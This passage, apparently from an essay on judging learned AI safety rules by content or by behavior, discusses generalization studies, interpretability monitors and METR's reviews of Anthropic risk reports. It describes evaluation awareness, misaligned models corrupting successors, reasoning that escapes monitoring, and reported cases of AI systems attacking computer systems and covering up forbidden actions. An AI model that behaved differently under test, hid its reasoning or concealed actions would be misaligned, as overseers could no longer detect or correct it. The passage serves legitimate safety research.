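A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of a weakness because the researchers removed the ambiguity about what to do by explicitly telling the models to generalize from the underlying value. The average rose only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step, without that instruction, lowered the average to 0.25. When the researchers named the values, the models accurately identified them in the options, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out which value explains a series of choices.

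The benchmark also covers only learning from a prompt, and its models are old by current standards. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, and the newest are the GPT-4.1 family from April 2025, so the average of 0.30 isn't a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026. The finding about size isn't safe to extrapolate either, because the larger Qwen2.5 models were the ones that resisted the option-A shortcut.

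This ambiguity gives developers a reason to change the training data. If every harmful request in the training set is also rude, refusing rude requests is a reasonable rule to infer from a poor sample. Adding polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones would give the model evidence about which feature matters.

### Predicting how a rule will generalize

Testing every possible confusion separately is impractical, so some researchers try to predict how a system will generalize. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, then let them choose between pairs of objects, most of which they had never seen together. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object, calculated separately for each agent, correctly predicted the more common choice in about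 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. An agent's preference between features may therefore depend on the objects and training setup. Agents also kept earlier goals after training on a new one.

Brown and Young modeled this by assuming that training on one object raises the value of others according to the features they share. In a simplified version where shape has a weight of 4 and color a weight of 1, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring 1/5. The full model estimates the weights from data and allows one feature to affect another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. All the agents had similar networks and were in similar mazes, so this shows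 that prediction is possible in a simple case.

For language models, the rate of a behavior in the training domain can help predict its rate elsewhere. In November, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same behavior in others. They found that

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

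where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For a given pair of domains, roughly the same a and b applied to several models and training settings. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for flattery (a median R² of 0.94) but less reliable for unsafe answers (0.67).

The line changed when the researchers trained only some layers. With unsafe medical advice, the slope b for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Two models can therefore give unsafe medical advice equally often but differ in how often they give unsafe do-it-yourself advice, so predicting one rate from the other requires knowing how the model was trained.

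An October study asked whether a model's internal representations could predict these effects before training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained four open models separately on 49 of them. They then measured how training on one value changed the model's support for each of the others, using scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is the rate of support before training and a′ the rate afterwards, the effect is

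(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5.

The researchers compared these effects with several measures of how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effects, while the best measures based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. One of these measures takes the average difference in activity between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. Comparing only the text of such responses did much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as the best internal measures.

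A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to test first but too weak to replace the test. Part of the gap from a perfect correlation is unavoidable because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that even the best symmetric score could reach a correlation of only 0.89.

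The low figure for descriptions is a reason for caution when judging a rule by its wording. Two values can sound alike but have little effect on each other in training, while others that sound unrelated change together. The internal measures find these links better, but the study checked them against only the 66 values on its list, so it would not have measured a change in any other value.

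## The arguments for each criterion

Gleave and colleagues argue for content when they object to judging a learned reward by the policies it produces. Applied to any learned safety rule, their argument has three premises:

1. After deployment, the system will meet situations that nobody tested.
2. Its behavior in testing fits more than one rule.
3. The rule it has determines what it does in the untested situations.

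If these are all true, an evaluator who wants to know whether the system is safe should find out what its rule says.

### Objections to the argument for content

Some systems can be tested on every situation they will meet in deployment. The warehouse controller had 100 possible inputs, so a tester could have tried them all. McKinney and colleagues made a similar concession about policies that will run only in their training environment. A behavioral test is enough for such systems until the range of inputs grows, as the controller's did when the owner fitted a faster motor.

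A language model accepts any text, so nobody can test more than a tiny share of its possible inputs. Evaluators may also test too late. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught recent problems such as an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and is preparing to do so itself, but testing only the final version clearly cannot catch an incident when it happens earlier in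 development.

Tested behavior always fits several rules, and simplicity seems to be a poor guide to which one a network will learn. Some people would object that most of these rules are as contrived as Kripke's quus, and that a network will probably learn the simplest. But the rival rules in the experiments weren't contrived, and "move right" is at least as simple as "go to the coin". In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues trained some of their networks with *weight decay*, which keeps the weights small and discourages memorization. It made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting, but one- and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting. Which rule is simplest seems to depend on the network, so an evaluator can't work it out from the rules alone.

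The premise that the rule determines what happens in untested situations is harder to defend, because behavior also depends on competence. A delivery robot may have a good rule against crossing playgrounds and cross one anyway because its camera doesn't recognize a playground under snow. With a learned reward, behavior also depends on the training algorithm, which Gleave and colleagues treat as a reason to examine the reward separately. That is a good reason for someone who has to repair the system, but it also means that a correct rule doesn't guarantee safe behavior. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that the rule, the system's abilities and its environment together determine what the system does.

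A system may also not follow a single rule. Many of the bracket networks followed nesting on only some of the new strings, and the two parts of the CoinRun agent fit different rules. One could reply that an evaluator only needs to know whether any rule the system might be following would cause harm in a situation it could meet. This works when there are a few candidate rules. But when a network follows nesting on half the strings for no apparent reason, the most accurate account of its rule is hard to distinguish from a record of its behavior.

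Even if the premises are true, a rule that differs from the intended one may be just as safe. For a car with weak brakes, a constraint that forbids the backward reachable tube is no worse than one that forbids only the wall, and in some uses it is better. The argument therefore supports finding out what the rule is, but it doesn't support rejecting every rule that differs from the intended one, which the content criterion requires when applied strictly.

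### The argument for behavior

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A system causes harm only through what it does.
2. Researchers check measures of content against behavior anyway.
3. Nobody can yet read a large model's rule reliably.

On this view, an evaluator should judge the behavior directly. Marks and colleagues came close to this with their behavioral definition of an objective.

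The claim that harm comes only through behavior is hard to deny, as long as behavior includes what a model does inside the company that built it. But an evaluator wants to prevent future harm, and tests are only a sample of what the model will do. Suppose 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the situations a model will meet, turn up no harmful act. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass every test about 5% of the time. At a million requests a day, it would commit about 300 harmful acts daily. This calculation is optimistic, because real tests aren't a random sample of future situations.

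A model may also act differently when it detects a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model with a harmful rule misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the others. If it never recognizes a test, its chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it recognizes 98% of them, it misbehaves in only one test in 1,000 on average, and its chance of passing all 100 is about 90%. A perfect score is then almost no evidence that the rule is safe, and more tests of the same kind add little.

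Evaluators take this possibility seriously. In March, METR (2026), an organization that assesses AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened them. The tests had also missed some minor misconduct, so METR suspected that similar behavior remained undetected.

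Someone who favors the behavioral criterion can reply that the remedy is better tests. In January, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri, its automated tool for testing models' behavior, and made the scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. Ordinary use also provides behavioral evidence. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. However, this evidence comes only after people have been exposed to the risk, and a few weeks of use may not include the rare situation in which a bad rule matters.

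Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity and give a test result less weight if that activity shows the model recognized the test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of what such research can contribute.

### Checking content against behavior

Defenders of the behavioral criterion can point to how researchers validate their measures of content. Gleave and colleagues list five properties that a distance between rewards should have, and one is that it predicts how similar the trained policies will be. They also recommend reporting EPIC distances to supplement behavioral results. In the auditing experiments, researchers usually confirmed that a planted rule was present by testing the model's behavior. If behavior is the final test, measuring content may seem unnecessary.

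This doesn't follow, because a researcher can validate a measure in one place and use it in another. Doctors validate a blood test on patients who went on to develop a disease, then use it on people who have no symptoms. Similarly, EPIC distances measured in one maze predicted which rewards would work in an altered one. Such a measure is useful because it predicts behavior that can't be observed yet. How far to trust it depends on whether the new cases resemble those used for validation. EPIC's link to performance was also weak when all the rewards were fairly good.

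Some of the validation is also mathematical, such as the proof that shaping doesn't change an EPIC distance. No test of optimal policies could confirm that EPIC correctly distinguishes the heater's two rewards.

### Reading the rule of a large model

The strongest practical reason to rely on behavior is probably that rules are hard to read from a large model. The white-box tools in the audits often missed rules that researchers had planted. This difficulty applies to the models that AI companies release, but not to every learned rule. An evaluator can query a reward function or read a constraint written in temporal logic.

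*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how this difficulty has changed the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. A complete explanation has proved hard to get, and over the past year the team has moved toward research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

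So the people who build these tools largely accept the premise. They still don't think evaluators should go back to relying on behavior, because they expect behavioral evidence to get worse too. According to Lindsey, models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evaluators who read only outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems.

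Written reasoning falls partly under each criterion. It is an output, so reading it counts as a black-box method, but evaluators read it mainly to learn why the model acted as it did. If it becomes less informative, anyone who cares about the model's rule loses the evidence that is easiest to get. An internal monitor may then be worth adding, even if it is unreliable, as long as it catches some cases the other methods miss.

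Neither argument shows that one kind of evidence is enough on its own. An evaluator who finds that probes are unreliable has learned nothing about whether behavioral tests are reliable, and vice versa.

### What METR could not rule out

A recent dispute over evidence shows how the two judgments can come apart for real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious and widespread tendency to act against their developers' intentions that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

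- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training these models received would have produced it.
- Its assessment of the models' alignment makes it unlikely.

None of these grounds is decisive alone, but if they are independent, several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. They may share a weakness, though. If models can hide a harmful rule from an alignment assessment, the good record of earlier models is also less reassuring, because the company knows that record partly from similar assessments. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that misalignment confined to certain contexts is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

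In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public one made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

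The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during that process.

METR thus reached a fairly favorable verdict on likely harm but not on the evidence about the models' dispositions. Both verdicts can be right, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't cause that catastrophe, whatever its rule is. A lack of ability can make a good rule fail, as noted earlier, but it can also keep a bad rule from doing much damage. That protection lasts only while the model's abilities stay limited. An evaluator who recorded only the low risk would have little basis for predicting what a more capable model with the same disposition would do.

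### Content as a predictor

Li and colleagues take a position between the two criteria. They study a network's internal activity but judge their interpretation by whether it predicts what the network will do with new inputs. They compare these predictions to the tolerances supplied with an engineered instrument, which show users where it may fail.

Li and colleagues describe this aim as *instrumentalist*, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. A *realist* would want to know whether a bracket network really contains a procedure for checking nesting, but Li and colleagues only need that description to predict the network's answers. Instrumentalism also weakens the objection that there may be no fact about which rule a network has, since a description can be useful for prediction without being the only correct one.

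Google DeepMind's interpretability team has similarly turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks toward solving specific safety problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025. The team now measures its progress by results on test tasks that stand in for those problems.

On this view, a measure of content is worth having if adding it to behavioral tests improves predictions. Suppose 100 models pass every test, but 20 of them have a rule that will fail after deployment. A probe flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. If the developer deploys only the 77 unflagged models, 5 of them will fail, so the failure rate drops from 20% to about 6.5%. A developer who used the probe alone on untested models might make many mistakes, but it is useful here because it helps distinguish between models that all passed the same tests.

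To learn those error rates, someone has to find out which models fail under new conditions, and the predictor may not work under other conditions. Learning them is harder for a company with one large model than it was with hundreds of bracket networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads play a smaller part in larger models.

A predictor can also stop working when developers train for it. A developer who noticed only that sign-matching heads correlated with nesting might have encouraged more of them and made the network follow nesting less. HARC's training on the harm and refusal signals raised a similar problem. Correlations may be enough for deciding which models to test further, but someone who wants to change a model needs to know what causes its behavior.

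### If prediction were perfect

If a rule's content matters only because it predicts behavior, an evaluator who could already predict everything a system would do might have no further use for the content. Whether that's true depends on what the predictions cover.

One reason to want the rule anyway is that people can inspect it. Someone who read the learned navigation formula could notice its gap at green regions without having suspected it, whereas an evaluator with a perfect predictor would still have to think of the right situation to ask about. This advantage would disappear if the predictor could also search all possible situations and report every harmful one.

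Another reason is that people may want to correct the rule. Lindsey says that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which features of the situation drove its decision, partly to explain the cause to the public. They can't learn what to change from a prediction that the model would do the same thing again. When the warehouse floor got wet, the engineer could identify the number to correct by knowing that the controller calculated a stopping distance. An engineer with a perfect predictor could instead predict the effect of one repair after another, but the predictor would have to work for the altered system as well as the original.

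People may also want to reuse a rule in another system. AIRL trained policies alongside its rewards, and someone who could predict every move those policies made would have found no problem with those policies in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for those moves but not for the moves of a policy learning from scratch. A developer who planned to reuse the rewards needed to know this, and predictions about the original policies couldn't have revealed it. The same is true of a constraint that one car learns and another car uses.

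In each of these cases, the content matters because the predictions left out some behavior, either of the same system after a change or of another system with the same rule. If the predictions covered that behavior too, it would be hard to name a safety reason for preferring one rule to another. For example, if the warehouse's two controllers gave the same answers for every input, after every repair and in every other vehicle, an evaluator would have no reason to care which one used a table. But the evaluator would then be comparing far more than the behavior of one system, and for reward functions this would come close to comparing their content.
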